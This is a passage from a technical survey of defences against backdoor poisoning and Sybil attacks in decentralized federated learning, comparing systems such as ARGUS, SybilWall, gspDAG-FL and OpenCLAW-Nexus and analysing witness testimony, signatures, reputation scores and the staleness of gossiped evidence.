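ARGUS was also effective against triggers of other shapes, sizes and positions. On CIFAR-10, attack success ranged from 1.8% for a single pixel to 13.1% for a cross in the centre. Nodes rejected 99.3% of the updates that carried the cross, so missed detections are unlikely to explain its higher success rate. Perhaps the cross hides enough of the object to cause some errors even without a backdoor.

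The experimenters chose all these triggers by hand, and all were simple patches. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, argue that such tests underestimate attackers. They compared thirteen defences, not including ARGUS, on 20 nodes with 15% attackers, and measured attack success at the worst-affected honest node. IBA, an attack that optimizes its trigger to get past filters, succeeded at least 67% of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10. With non-IID data, Multi-Krum held an attack called Neurotoxin to 20.5% success, but IBA reached 79.3%. In a separate test on six kinds of graph, only two of the thirteen defences suppressed the backdoor on all of them. Multi-Krum therefore did well against simple patches but not against optimized triggers, and ARGUS has not yet been tested against optimized triggers.

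Biswas and colleagues also exclude semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural feature such as the colour of a car. Such a feature doesn't correspond to a fixed patch of pixels, so the nodes would have nothing to recover and compare.

### Where honest witnesses run out

With the default graph and $\kappa=1$, attack success stayed at or below 6.5% as the number of attackers rose from one to five. On networks of 32 nodes, attack success was 1.6% with three neighbours per node, 3.5% on a ring and 0.6% on a random graph. On the ring, Biswas and colleagues spaced the attackers apart so that an honest witness was always available.

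In a fully connected network of eight nodes, four were attackers and $\kappa$ was 3. An honest node that suspected an attacker had three honest witnesses, and all three had to confirm the suspicion. Even if each had a two-in-three chance of recovering a matching trigger, all three would do so only about 30% of the time. Nodes rejected 16.4% of the malicious updates, and the attack success rate reached 26%.

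Attackers can escape if they form a majority around one of their own, even without a majority in the whole network. In one test with four attackers, an attacker had two malicious neighbours and one honest one. The honest neighbour had nobody to confirm its suspicions, and the backdoor succeeded there 15.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.4%. The other honest nodes connected to it recognized the backdoor in its updates and rejected them, which kept the damage local. On a ring with two adjacent attackers, the backdoor succeeded 48.5% of the time at the honest node on either side, compared with an average of 5.7% at the others.

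In general, honest nodes cannot convict an attacker that has at most $\kappa$ honest neighbours unless a malicious witness helps them. In a network with fixed membership, the harm is limited because such an attacker can send its updates directly to at most $\kappa$ honest nodes. In an open network, an attacker could give each honest node its own Sybil and link the Sybils to each other. With $\kappa=1$, every honest node would then have a malicious neighbour that no other honest node can observe. The assumption of $\kappa+1$ honest neighbours rules this out, but SybilWall's threat model allows it. Relayed records could still match those Sybils if their models are similar.

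### How soon attackers are ejected

Biswas and colleagues derive bounds on how likely a node is to eject a given neighbour. Suppose the node rejects that neighbour's update with probability $p$ in each round, independently of other rounds. The chance that two rejections in a row begin in a particular round and lead to ejection is

$$\pi(p)=p^2\left[1-(1-p)^3\right]$$

On CIFAR-10, nodes wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest updates, which makes $\pi$ about 4 in a million. Such a sequence could begin in 48 of the 50 rounds, so the chance of ejecting a given honest neighbour is at most 0.02%. Nodes accepted 20% of malicious updates, so $p$ is 0.8 for attackers. The chance that a node has not ejected an attacker after 50 rounds is at most 33.7% by a simple bound and below 0.01% by a tighter one.

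False alarms tend to cluster, which makes two in a row more likely. With the correlation that Biswas and colleagues measured, the bound for an honest neighbour rises to 0.62%. This bound is for one node judging one neighbour. The default network has 36 such pairs of honest nodes, so the chance that at least one honest node ejects another within 50 rounds could be as high as 22%. On FEMNIST, where the false rejection rate is 27%, the formula for independent rounds gives a value above 1, which is no use as a bound on a probability.

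The 20% error rate for attackers is too optimistic because it is averaged over the whole run, including the rounds after ejection, when a node rejects everything automatically. The data that Biswas and colleagues used to measure correlations give a better idea of how long ejection takes. These data contain 643 pairs of consecutive rounds from before ejection, over three runs with six links each between an attacker and an honest node. That is about 36 rounds per link, whereas a constant detection rate of 80% would lead to ejection after about four. Attackers probably last longer because a half-planted backdoor leaves little for the witnesses to recover.

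The timing may also explain why the backdoor succeeded less often under ARGUS than in the earlier experiment. There, honest nodes rejected three quarters of the malicious updates throughout training, and the backdoor still succeeded 34% of the time. ARGUS rejected a similar share, but the backdoor succeeded only 2.9% of the time. ARGUS seems to miss malicious updates mostly in the early rounds, before ejection cuts the attacker off completely.

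Biswas and colleagues also prove that training still converges. Once the attackers are gone, an occasional false rejection acts like a link that fails at random. The models improve at a rate comparable to ordinary decentralized learning, though more false rejections slow them down. A second result covers the whole run, including the phase in which attackers are ejected, whose length grows only logarithmically with the number of links to attackers. The proofs assume that honest nodes always stay trusted and that their models remain within bounds while attackers are active. They also assume that all honest nodes have the same number of links after the attackers have gone, which is rarely the case. The proofs concern only the loss on honest data, and a model can do well on those data and still contain a backdoor, so the evidence that ARGUS removes backdoors comes from the experiments.

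### The cost of testing every model

Querying witnesses only about suspicious updates saves few queries when data is strongly non-IID, because a node would flag about 82% of its neighbours' updates. With three neighbours and two witnesses for each, that makes about five queries per round. The replies are small, so traffic on CIFAR-10 grew only from 59.25 to 59.32 megabytes per round.

Computing time is the larger overhead. Witnesses can answer only if they have tested the model too, so every node tests every neighbour it has not ejected, in every round. The work is proportional to the number of neighbours, classes and refinement steps. On TinyImageNet, with three neighbours, 200 classes and three steps, that is about 1,800 gradient steps per round, and a round took nine times as long as without a defence (292 seconds instead of 33). On FEMNIST it took 3.7 times as long. The ratio would be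 lower if nodes did more training between exchanges, since testing time doesn't depend on how much they train.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that once a node has flagged a target class, it could concentrate on that class and only spot-check the others, because an attacker who switched targets would have to plant a new backdoor from scratch. On TinyImageNet, this could cut the main part of the overhead by up to a factor of 100. They have not tested it, and under non-IID data, where most flags are false alarms, a node could easily concentrate on the wrong class.

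## When a relayed claim can be believed

The more of a piece of second-hand evidence a node can check for itself, the more it can trust that evidence. In SybilWall, a dishonest relay cannot alter the history it passes on because the source has signed it, but a witness in ARGUS can lie about its test result. The table lists some claims a node might hear about another node, K, from easiest to hardest to verify.

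| Claim | Evidence attached | What the receiver can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| K sent two versions of its model in round 40 | Both versions, signed by K | The whole claim | Whether K did it on purpose |
| K averaged its neighbours' values wrongly | Signed inputs and K's signed result | The arithmetic | Whether the inputs were honest |
| K sent this model in round 40 | K's signature | That K's key signed the model | Whether K trained honestly |
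| K's model contains a backdoor | A trigger recovered by a witness | Whether the trigger works on the receiver's copy of the model | Whether an attacker planted it |
| K is untrustworthy | None | Nothing | The whole claim |

### What a signature proves

A node signs a message with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the node signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A relay therefore cannot blame another node for a model that node never sent.

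The signature doesn't show how K produced the model, and an attacker can validly sign a poisoned update. Each Sybil can also have its own key, so a hundred valid signatures may all come from one attacker.

In decentralized learning, the node that signed a poisoned model may not be the one that poisoned it. If an honest node B averages node A's poisoned model into its own and signs the result, the signature correctly identifies B as the sender, but the poison came from A.

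### Two signed versions of one message

Signatures are most useful against equivocation. If K signs two different models for the same round, anyone can verify the pair as proof without trusting the node that relayed it. A dishonest relay can withhold the proof but cannot fake one. If K signs a hash of each model, the proof needs only the two hashes and their signatures. Each signature has to cover the round number, or K could claim the two models belong to different rounds.

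Unsigned hashes are weaker evidence than signed ones. Suppose A and B compare hashes of the models K sent them, and the hashes differ. K may have sent them different models, or A or B may have reported a false hash. A third node cannot tell which of the three lied.

SybilWall assumes equivocation cannot happen, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest using an existing algorithm to prevent it. Because the histories are signed, nodes could detect many cases themselves by comparing different versions from the same round.

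Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, build such a comparison into the exchange of models. In their system, gspDAG-FL, models travel through the network unmixed, and nodes average them only at the end of each training epoch:

1. After local training, K signs a record of its model's origin. The record contains K's identity, the epoch, a hash of the model and a hash of the event that introduced it.
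2. K sends the model to one neighbour, with a signed proof that names the sender, the receiver and the model's origin.
3. The neighbour checks the proof and the model, countersigns the proof and later forwards the model unchanged.
4. The neighbour also sends the countersigned proof, without the model, to a group of "full nodes". They combine these proofs into a graph of which node received which model from whom.
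5. If the full nodes find two different origins from K for the same epoch, they exclude all of K's models for that epoch.

Suppose K sends one model to A and another to B. If both are honest, they report what they received, and the full nodes find two model hashes where there should be one. K could send the second model only to accomplices who do not report it. But as soon as an accomplice forwards it to an honest node, that node's report exposes the conflict.

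The full nodes must also agree on which origins to accept. They use virtual voting, in which each node calculates from the graph how the others would vote, given what had reached them, so no node needs to send a ballot. More than two thirds of the full nodes must then confirm an origin, and the same share must sign the certificate that ends the exchange. In the default experiment, six of the 15 nodes were full nodes, so a certificate needed five signatures. Any two groups of five share at least four nodes, and the design tolerates one dishonest full node out of six. Two conflicting certificates would therefore need at least three honest nodes to sign both, but honest nodes sign only one certificate per epoch.

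### What gspDAG-FL leaves to each node

The certificate establishes which model K originated, but Taherpour and Wang are clear that it does not show the model is safe. Each node checks that separately. Before accepting a model, it measures how far the model is from its own previous one and whether it has moved in an unusual direction. After certification, it runs a private audit, comparing the outputs of the two models on its own validation data:

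$$d(z)=\max_{x}\;\|o(x;z)-o(x;\theta)\|$$

Here $o(x;z)$ is the output of the received model $z$ for input $x$, and $\theta$ is the node's own previous model. The node removes any model whose $d$ exceeds the median by more than three times the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. If five models have $d$ values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the median is 1.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so the limit is 1.5 and the node removes the last model.

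The validation data contain no triggers, and a well-made backdoor changes a model's outputs very little on clean data. A backdoored model with a difference of 1.3 would pass. Taherpour and Wang prove that the audit separates good models from bad ones, but only if the bad models are a minority and have clearly larger differences than the good ones. They also assume that poisoning has not already shifted the node's own previous model.

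In the experiments, two of the 15 nodes were Byzantine and one was "lazy", meaning that it resent old models instead of training. The system detected 96.1% of the invalid models in an image task with handwritten digits and 95.7% in a language task. The false-alarm rates were 0.35% and 0.34%.

In Taherpour and Wang's experiments, nodes sent 300 invalid models during the first 100 epochs of the digit task. These models had unusual distances or directions, contained backdoors, or were replays of old models. The distance check caught 150, the direction check 88 and the private audit 50, while 12 escaped. None of the attackers equivocated, so the experiments tested the filters but not the signed history, which produces proof. Taherpour and Wang also measured learning quality only on clean data, so the results do not show how often the backdoors worked.

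This division of labour is still sensible. Nodes share evidence that others can verify and keep their judgements of a model private, so a dishonest node cannot influence another node's audit by lying about its own.

### Recomputing a neighbour's value

Sometimes a node can check another node's work directly. In a consensus network, nodes hold numbers, such as sensor readings, and average them repeatedly until they agree. In *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021), each node sends its new value along with the values it received in the previous step, so its neighbours can repeat the calculation.

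In their example, node 2 holds 10 and its four neighbours hold 8, 4, 9 and 6. The rule is to take the plain average:

$$\frac{10+8+4+9+6}{5}=7.4$$

Node 2 therefore has to send 7.4, together with the five inputs. If it sends 9 instead, any neighbour can calculate that the inputs do not average to 9. Node 2 could make them average to 9 by falsely reporting that node 9 sent 14 instead of 6, but node 9 also receives the list and can compare it with the value it sent.

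This protection fails if node 9 is an accomplice and keeps quiet. Detection then requires an honest node linked to both node 9 and node 2, which received 6 from node 9 and now sees node 2 report 14. Yuan and Ishii prove that their method catches two misbehaving neighbours if and only if the two have an honest neighbour in common. If the network contains at most $f$ attackers, this condition holds whenever every linked pair of nodes has at least $f-1$ common neighbours. A misbehaving pair accounts for two of the attackers, so at most $f-2$ of its common neighbours can be malicious and at least one must be honest.

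In this version of the method, trusted mobile nodes verify each detection and announce it to the whole network. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same recomputation without trusted nodes. Each normal node broadcasts the identities of the attackers it has caught, and the other nodes cut their links to those attackers and choose new neighbours. The algorithm does not have receivers verify an accusation, although they could if the broadcast included the signed inputs and result.

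Recomputation detects a node that breaks the averaging rule, but not one that starts from a false value. Yuan and Ishii acknowledge that a malicious node with an extreme starting value looks the same as an honest node with an extreme reading, so they can only reject starting values outside a fixed range. Gao and colleagues assume that no attack happens at the start.

### Why private data block this check in learning

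A node can verify a neighbor's averaging step by recomputing it, but it can't verify the training that follows this way. In the three-node line, A, B and C had models of 3, 6 and 12, so B's average was 7. If B forwards A's signed model, C has all the inputs and can confirm that B should start its next round of training from 7. If B then trains on its own data and sends 9, C knows that training changed the model by +2, but an attacker might have produced the same change with poisoned data. To check, C would need B's data, which decentralized learning is meant to keep private.

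In a consensus network, each node chooses its first value, and other nodes cannot check that choice. The update rule determines every later value, so other nodes can check those. In decentralized learning, every round of training adds something that other nodes cannot check.

Recomputation would still give C access to B's own update, which SybilWall's receivers lack. Nodes could then compare update histories, as FoolsGold does, instead of the weaker model histories. But B's averaging weights would have to be public, whereas in SybilWall they depend on the records in B's private database. An attacker could also use a Sybil to supply a false input. If B is malicious and wants its starting model to appear to be 9, a Sybil neighbour can sign whatever model brings the average to 9. The Sybil can attribute that value to its training, whereas in a consensus network it would have to explain how it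 arrived at it.

Even a cryptographic proof that B trained correctly would not show that its update is free of poisoning. In label flipping and simple backdoor attacks, the attacker trains correctly on poisoned data, so it could provide the same proof.

### Accusations backed by proof

An accusation can include its own proof when there is a public standard for what the accused node should have sent. *OPTIMUMP2P* (Nicolaou, Obi and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from blockchain networks. Its protocol spreads messages rather than models, but it must handle a similar kind of contamination.

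The publisher splits a message into $k$ parts and sends out fragments, each of which is a random weighted sum of the parts. Relays combine the fragments they receive into new ones. A receiver can recover the message from any $k$ fragments, provided none is a weighted sum of the others, and check it against the published hash. If a malicious node sends a false fragment, honest relays may mix it into their own fragments and pass the corruption on.

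Suppose the message has two parts, 3 and 5. A fragment with weights 2 and 1 should have the value 2·3 + 5 = 11. If node E signs a fragment with these weights but the value 12, node A can forward the signed fragment to its neighbours as proof. A neighbour that has recovered the message can confirm the error and stop accepting fragments from E. Node A cannot forge this evidence because it does not have E's key.

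Honest relays that mixed in the false fragment have also signed false fragments, so they would be judged malicious on the same evidence. Nicolaou and colleagues therefore let a node report itself when it realizes that its fragments are contaminated. The node then stops sending until it can recover the message. Its neighbours quarantine it, check what it sends next and readmit it when it sends a valid fragment. ARGUS, by contrast, can permanently eject an honest node that has absorbed a backdoor.

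In the pseudocode for the accusation procedure, a receiver that has not yet recovered the message adds the accused node to its list of malicious nodes, even though it cannot yet test the fragment given as evidence. An attacker could therefore frame an honest node by attaching one of that node's valid fragments to an accusation. Receivers could avoid this by waiting until they can test the fragment before listing the node.

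This kind of proof depends on the published hash, which fixes the one correct message. There is no such standard for an honest model update, because many updates are possible and the right one depends on private data. The receiver can therefore usually weigh an accusation of poisoning but not verify it.

### Witnesses who lie or stay silent

Requiring more confirmations, as ARGUS does by raising $\kappa$, makes it harder for malicious witnesses to frame an honest node but easier for them to shield an accomplice.

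A witness's testimony is more useful if the receiver can test part of it. Besides comparing triggers, an ARGUS node could add the witness's trigger to its own validation images and run them through its copy of the suspect's model. The random triggers that liars sent in the experiments by Biswas and colleagues would probably fail this test. However, a more careful liar could compute a pattern that fools the honest model. Such patterns exist for image classifiers without any backdoor, so the test would make lying harder but wouldn't prevent it.

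An unanswered query is harder to interpret than a reply, because the witness may be shielding an accomplice or its connection may have failed. ARGUS treats it the same as a reply of "not suspicious", since neither counts as a confirmation. A missing message can count as evidence only if the receiver knows that one was due. In gspDAG-FL, every node sends the full nodes a signed certificate at each step, even when it has nothing to report, so the full nodes can tell when one is missing. In Yuan and Ishii's method, nodes know who their neighbours' neighbours are, so they notice if a value is missing from a list. In SybilWall, relays choose which records to forward at random, so a Sybil can always withhold the one that would expose it without looking suspicious.

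The attacker can also supply the witnesses. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe majority voting as a typical target for Sybils, because the attacker can create enough of them to outnumber the honest voters. Limiting the witnesses to the suspect's direct neighbours helps only if the attacker cannot choose its links. SybilWall's threat model allows a node up to eight neighbours and guarantees that one of them is honest, so as many as seven could be Sybils that make false claims about the node.

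### Keeping score with a Beta reputation

If a node cannot verify individual reports, it can keep track of how other nodes have performed over time. OpenCLAW-Nexus, the system that Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in the paper of that name, does this with a Beta reputation. Each node has a count $\alpha$ of good outcomes and a count $\beta$ of bad ones. After each round, the system updates both:

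$$\alpha\leftarrow\lambda\alpha+o,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\lambda\beta+(1-o),\qquad r=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The outcome $o$ is 1 if the node's update was useful and 0 otherwise. The reputation $r$ is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. Both counts start at 1, so a new node has a reputation of 0.5. The ageing factor $\lambda$ of 0.95 gives old outcomes less weight.

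| History | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New node | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 bad rounds | 0.90 | 2.85 | 0.24 |
| 10 good rounds | 8.62 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 50 good rounds | 18.54 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50 good rounds, then 10 bad | 11.10 | 8.07 | 0.58 |
| 50 good rounds, then 23 bad | 5.70 | 13.88 | 0.29 |

The sum of the two counts shows how much evidence the score is based on. A new node and a long-standing node with mixed results may both have a reputation of 0.5, but the sum is 2 for the new node and approaches 20 for the long-standing one. OpenCLAW-Nexus bars nodes from sensitive tasks until the sum reaches 10, which takes 12 rounds.

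Reputation determines which nodes take part in training, how much weight their updates get and how much their votes count on whether to accept a new model. An attacker can therefore benefit from behaving well at first. A node that behaves well for 50 rounds can then send 12 harmful updates before its reputation drops below that of a newcomer. It keeps its vote for another ten rounds, because voting requires a reputation above 0.3. Jia and colleagues call this "reputation farming" and leave its analysis to future work.

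### Who decides whether an update was good

In OpenCLAW-Nexus, at least three evaluators judge each update by majority vote. Each tests whether the update improves accuracy on a different part of a public set of 5,000 images. If the system drew three evaluators at random from a pool in which a fifth were malicious, attackers would hold a majority about 10% of the time. One bad verdict does little harm, but a group of Sybils large enough to dominate the pool could control reputations.

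Jia and colleagues try to detect collusion by testing whether pairs of nodes have statistically related votes, at a significance level of 1%. Honest evaluators' votes are also related, because they judge the same updates, and they agreed 82% of the time. A network of 1,000 nodes also has almost 500,000 pairs, so testing every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons would flag about 5,000 by chance, even if all votes were independent.

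Honest evaluators can also give misleading reports about backdoors. They measure accuracy on clean images, so they record a good outcome for an update that improves accuracy but also plants a backdoor. Jia and colleagues tested a backdoor attack but reported only clean accuracy, not how often the backdoor worked.

With 20% of nodes reversing their updates, the system reached 72.6% accuracy on photographs of objects. BALANCE reached 71.4%, and FLTrust, which relies on a central server with trusted data, 73.1%. Most of these results come from single runs, and Jia and colleagues describe the advantage over BALANCE as modest.

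The reputations of honest and unreliable nodes took about 50 rounds to separate. Until then, the method did about as well as ordinary averaging, so an attacker has plenty of time to spread a backdoor. The unreliable nodes ended with a reported reputation below 0.4, which is puzzlingly low. They sent incorrect updates 40% of the time, so their reputation should have been about 0.6 if evaluators judged every update correctly. Either some of their correct updates also counted as bad, or another penalty lowered their scores.

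Another experiment added 300 Sybils to 1,000 honest nodes. The network made the right decision about a proposed model 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when new identities had to do five seconds of computation and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed stake. Honest nodes were at about 0.85 and Sybils at their starting value of 0.5, which gave the Sybils roughly 15% of the total voting weight. At those values, about 840 Sybils could prevent honest nodes from reaching the 67% needed to accept a model, and about 3,450 could approve a model of their own. New identities must wait 100 cycles before joining the most important votes, but that only delays an attacker who can create them freely.

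### Discounting reports that contradict experience

Jia and colleagues attach reputation scores to gossip messages but give no rule for weighing a score from another node. Sonja Buchegger and Jean-Yves Le Boudec developed such a rule in the early 2000s for mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices forward each other's data without fixed infrastructure. In their reputation system, each node also keeps Beta counts of other nodes' behaviour. When a node receives a report from a source it does not yet trust, it compares the report with its own record and ignores the report if the two differ too much. Otherwise, it adds the reported counts to its own at a reduced weight.

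Suppose A has counts of 9 and 1 for K, which give K a reputation of 0.9, and A ignores reports that differ from its own value by 0.5 or more. B reports counts of 8 and 2, or 0.8. A accepts the report and adds B's counts to its own with a weight of 0.2. A's counts become 10.6 and 1.4, which lowers K's reputation to 0.88. C then reports counts of 1 and 9, or 0.1. This differs from A's value by about 0.8, so A ignores the report and lowers its trust in C as a witness.

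Under this rule, a liar can influence A only with reports close to what A already believes, and A gives even those little weight. Buchegger and Le Boudec also keep a node's reliability as a witness separate from its behaviour as a participant. OpenCLAW-Nexus uses one score for both, so a node can earn voting power by sending useful updates and then use that power to lie.

For poisoned updates, however, the rule may discard the most important evidence. A node in a mobile network can often observe whether a neighbour forwards data, but a backdoor is designed to escape such observation. In SybilWall's similarity test, the lone Sybil looks like a node's most trustworthy neighbour until a record arrives from elsewhere. If A's good opinion of K rests on the same limited view, C may be the only witness who has found the attack, and A will ignore C's report for that reason. Non-IID data make this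 worse, because honest witnesses with different data can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

The rule therefore works better for testimony than for proof. A node should accept a pair of conflicting signed messages as proof against their sender, even if it previously had a good opinion of that sender.

### How many paths a claim needs

A node must know what a distant node actually said before it can weigh the statement. If up to $f$ relays may be faulty and messages are unsigned, the network needs a connectivity of at least $2f+1$, meaning that it stays connected after any $2f$ nodes are removed. Danny Dolev established this bound for agreement among honest nodes in *The Byzantine Generals Strike Again* (1982). Agreement also requires more than $3f$ nodes in total.

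If at most $f$ relays are faulty, a receiver can recover a relayed value by majority vote over $2f+1$ paths that share no relays. In a $(2f+1)$-connected network, any two nodes without a direct link have at least that many such paths. Faulty relays can corrupt at most $f$ of the copies, so at least $f+1$ arrive intact. With $f=2$ and five paths, a receiver that gets the values 7, 7, 7, 4 and 4 can safely choose 7. With only four paths, it might get 7, 7, 4 and 4, and it could not tell which pair was false.

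With signatures, a connectivity of $f+1$ is enough. A faulty relay can drop a signed message but cannot change it, so the receiver needs only one path without a faulty relay, and $f+1$ separate paths must include at least one. For $f=2$, signatures reduce the number of paths needed from five to three. The underlying result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which showed that signed messages allow agreement as long as the honest nodes remain connected to each other.

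The larger bound can be hard to meet, as in Yuan and Ishii's fully distributed method, which uses unsigned values. To check a neighbour's inputs, a node must either hear each input directly from its source or have $2f+1$ two-step paths to that source. In a connected network where every node has three links, as in the main ARGUS experiments, this is possible for $f=1$ only if the network has four or six nodes. When attackers altered the values they forwarded in simulations with 100 randomly placed sensors, the method did worse than just discarding extreme values. It did much better after Yuan and Ishii added 16 longer-range relays.

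Their nodes also accept an accusation once $f+1$ others have made it, since at least one of the accusers must be honest. This works in a consensus network because an honest node with the correct inputs does not make false accusations. In learning, honest nodes can raise false alarms, so one honest mistake and $f$ lies would be enough to convict an innocent node.

All these thresholds depend on a known limit $f$ on the number of faulty nodes, but an attacker with unlimited Sybils can exceed any limit. If a node requires ten matching accusations, the attacker can create ten Sybils to make them. Signed records are more resistant because extra Sybils cannot alter them or remove an existing path between honest nodes. But Sybils can still sign false testimony, occupy links that honest nodes could have used and crowd genuine records out of a random relay. To make $f$ meaningful, a network has to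 limit who can join, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse warn that such controls make it less accessible and slow its adoption.

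## How old the evidence is when it arrives

Even a signed record from an honest relay can arrive too late, because poisoned updates cross every link in every round, while a SybilWall record crosses a link only when a relay happens to select it. ARGUS largely avoids this delay because its witnesses test the same model in the same round.

### Waiting for a draw

In the worked example with 67 records to choose from, a relay had a 4.2% chance per round of drawing one particular direct neighbour's record. If that chance stays constant, the average wait is 1/0.042, or about 24 rounds. About half of all deliveries come within 16 rounds, but some take far longer.

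More relays shorten the wait. Suppose three relays are each linked to both the distant Sybil and the node that needs its record. The chance that at least one draws the record in a given round is $1-0.958^3$, or about 12%, so the average wait falls to about 8 rounds.

Longer routes increase the delay. If the record has to pass through two relays in a row, the second one holds it at distance 2, where its chance of passing the record on is only 1.9% per round. That adds about 53 rounds, for a total of 77. Three separate routes of this kind would reduce the average to about 36 rounds, which is more than a third of 77 because the second wait on each route can't begin until the first has ended.

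In the undefended 16-node network of Biswas and colleagues, the backdoor's average success rate passed 50% within 80 rounds. Their network and attack were different, but a defence that takes 77 rounds to deliver its evidence could fail to prevent much of the damage.

A record's age on arrival is usually much less than the time the receiver waited for it. A relay next to the Sybil gets a new history every round, so the copy it sends is only a round or two old. With two relays, the first refreshes the second's copy about every 24 rounds while the second has yet to draw it. After delivery, the receiver's copy ages until the next one arrives.

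These figures assume honest relays, independent draws and a database of constant size. Early in training, a node may know only its direct neighbours, which would give each of seven records a 14% chance of being drawn. That chance falls as the database grows. The figures are also for one particular record, so a match can arrive sooner if other Sybils have similar models.

### Counting versions

Research on gossip networks offers a more general way to measure staleness. Kaswan, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Age of Information in Gossip Networks*, distinguish two measures. The age of information is the time since the source generated a node's latest copy. Version age is the number of versions by which that copy is behind the source:

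$$X_i(t)=N_0(t)-N_i(t)$$

Here $N_0(t)$ is the source's version number at time $t$ and $N_i(t)$ is the version number at node $i$. An hour-old copy has a version age of 0 if the source hasn't changed since. In SybilWall, each node signs one new history per round, so a record's version age is the number of rounds it is behind.

*Network Connectivity–Information Freshness Tradeoff in Information Dissemination Over Networks* (Srivastava and Ulukus, 2024) studies a single source whose updates spread through $n$ nodes. The source produces new versions at random times and at an average rate of $\lambda_e$. It sends its latest version to randomly chosen nodes at a total rate of $\lambda$. Each node also sends out its own copy at a total rate of $\lambda$, divided equally among its neighbours. A node that receives a copy keeps whichever version is newer.

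To find the average version age, they use a recursion that Yates developed for sets of nodes. Let $v_j$ be the average version age of the freshest copy among $j$ adjacent nodes on a ring. Three kinds of event change it:

- A new version at the source raises it by 1.
- A delivery from the source to any of the $j$ nodes resets it to 0.
- A delivery from a node just outside the group replaces it with the age for the enlarged group of $j+1$ nodes, if that is lower.

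In the long run, the increases and decreases balance, which gives

$$v_j=\frac{\lambda_e+\lambda v_{j+1}}{\lambda j/n+\lambda},\qquad v_n=\frac{\lambda_e}{\lambda}$$

With four nodes and $\lambda_e=\lambda$, the calculation starts from the whole ring and works down to one node:

$$v_4=1,\quad v_3=\frac{1+1}{1.75}\approx1.14,\quad v_2=\frac{1+1.14}{1.5}\approx1.43,\quad v_1=\frac{1+1.43}{1.25}\approx1.94$$

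A single node is therefore almost two versions behind on average, while the best-informed of the four is one version behind.

### How age grows with the network

Version age depends heavily on the shape of the network. The next table gives its order of growth with all rates fixed. The grid and hypercube results are upper bounds.

| Network | Growth of a node's version age |
|---|---|
| Every node linked to every other | $\log n$ |
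| Hypercube, with $\log_2 n$ links per node | $\log n\,\log\log n$ |
| Square grid, with four links per node | $n^{1/3}$ |
| Ring, with two links per node | $\sqrt n$ |

With equal rates, the recursion gives a version age of about 12 on a ring of 100 nodes and about 24 on a ring of 400. In a fully connected network, the same increase in nodes raises the version age only from about 5 to between 6 and 7.

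Networks between these extremes give intermediate results. If each node on a ring is linked to the nearest $f$ nodes on either side, Srivastava and Ulukus find that version age grows no faster than $\log f+\sqrt{n/f}$. On a grid, the $n^{1/3}$ bound holds only if the short side is at least on the order of the square root of the long side, and a narrower grid behaves more like a ring.

*Age of Gossip in Ring Networks With Non-Poisson Updates* (Srivastava and Ulukus, 2026) explains where the square root comes from by looking at the $k$ nodes just upstream of a given node. The source reaches one of them about every $n/k$ units of time, and the update then crosses up to $k$ links. Increasing $k$ makes updates enter this region more often but take longer to get through it. The two delays balance when $k$ is about $\sqrt n$. On a grid, the region within $k$ links contains on the order of $k^2$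 nodes, so $n/k^2$ balances $k$ when $k$ is about $n^{1/3}$.

The 2026 paper also removes an unrealistic assumption. Earlier proofs for the ring required every link to carry updates at purely random times and at the same rate. The new proof allows each link its own timing pattern, provided the gaps between transmissions are independent and have a finite mean and variance. The source must still contact the nodes at purely random times. Once a node has received its first update, its version age at any moment remains on the order of $\sqrt n$ with high probability, whether updates travel around the ring in one direction or both.

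### From one source to thousands

These models' growth rates predict SybilWall's delays poorly because SybilWall spreads information differently. The models have one source, which can contact any node directly, whereas every node in SybilWall is the source of its own history and sends it only to its direct neighbours. Each node sends its history every round, so an update enters the network with almost no wait, but it reaches more distant nodes only by relay from one neighbour to the next.

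Records are also delayed because each SybilWall message carries only one of perhaps thousands, whereas every transmission in the single-source models carries the one piece of information being spread. In a network of 10,000 nodes, a node with eight neighbours would need about 1,250 rounds to refresh its records of all distant nodes, even if it never received a duplicate. The minimum time for a full refresh is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the network, not to its square root or logarithm.

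Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe SybilWall as having "boundless scalability", which is fair for the size of each message but not for the freshness of the evidence.

### What an old record can still match

A late record may still expose a Sybil because model histories are running sums, which change slowly. A record that is 24 rounds old contains 276 of the 300 models in the source's current history in round 300, or 92%, but only 52% in round 50. If training has settled, the missing models also point in much the same direction as the earlier ones, and cosine similarity ignores the difference in length between the old and current sums.

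Old evidence is also less harmful in itself than an old model. Taherpour and Wang found that nodes resending old models mainly slowed training, while malicious updates raised the level at which the error settled. A SybilWall node never averages relayed records, so an old record cannot slow training in this way, but it can lead the node to misjudge a neighbour.

The age gap makes such mistakes more likely. A node compares its direct neighbours' histories from the same round, but it compares a relayed record with histories from later rounds. This mismatch can make two Sybils look less alike without affecting the similarity between two honest neighbours. Werthenbach and Pouwelse didn't measure similarity at different record ages, so we don't know how quickly a record becomes less useful.

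A node could remove the mismatch by keeping the histories its neighbours sent in earlier rounds. Each relayed record carries a signed round number, so the node could compare it with its neighbours' histories as of the same round. For eight neighbours and 50 rounds, the node would have to store 400 model-sized objects, which is feasible for the small models in the SybilWall experiments but not for large ones.

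New identities raise a different problem because they have no history. An honest newcomer that starts from a neighbour's model will have a short history that closely resembles that neighbour's, so the similarity test may penalize both. An attacker can abandon a Sybil once its record has spread and return under a new name. If the new Sybil sends similar poisoned models, the old record may still match it from the start. The SybilWall experiments did not test either case.

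### When a node changes its behaviour

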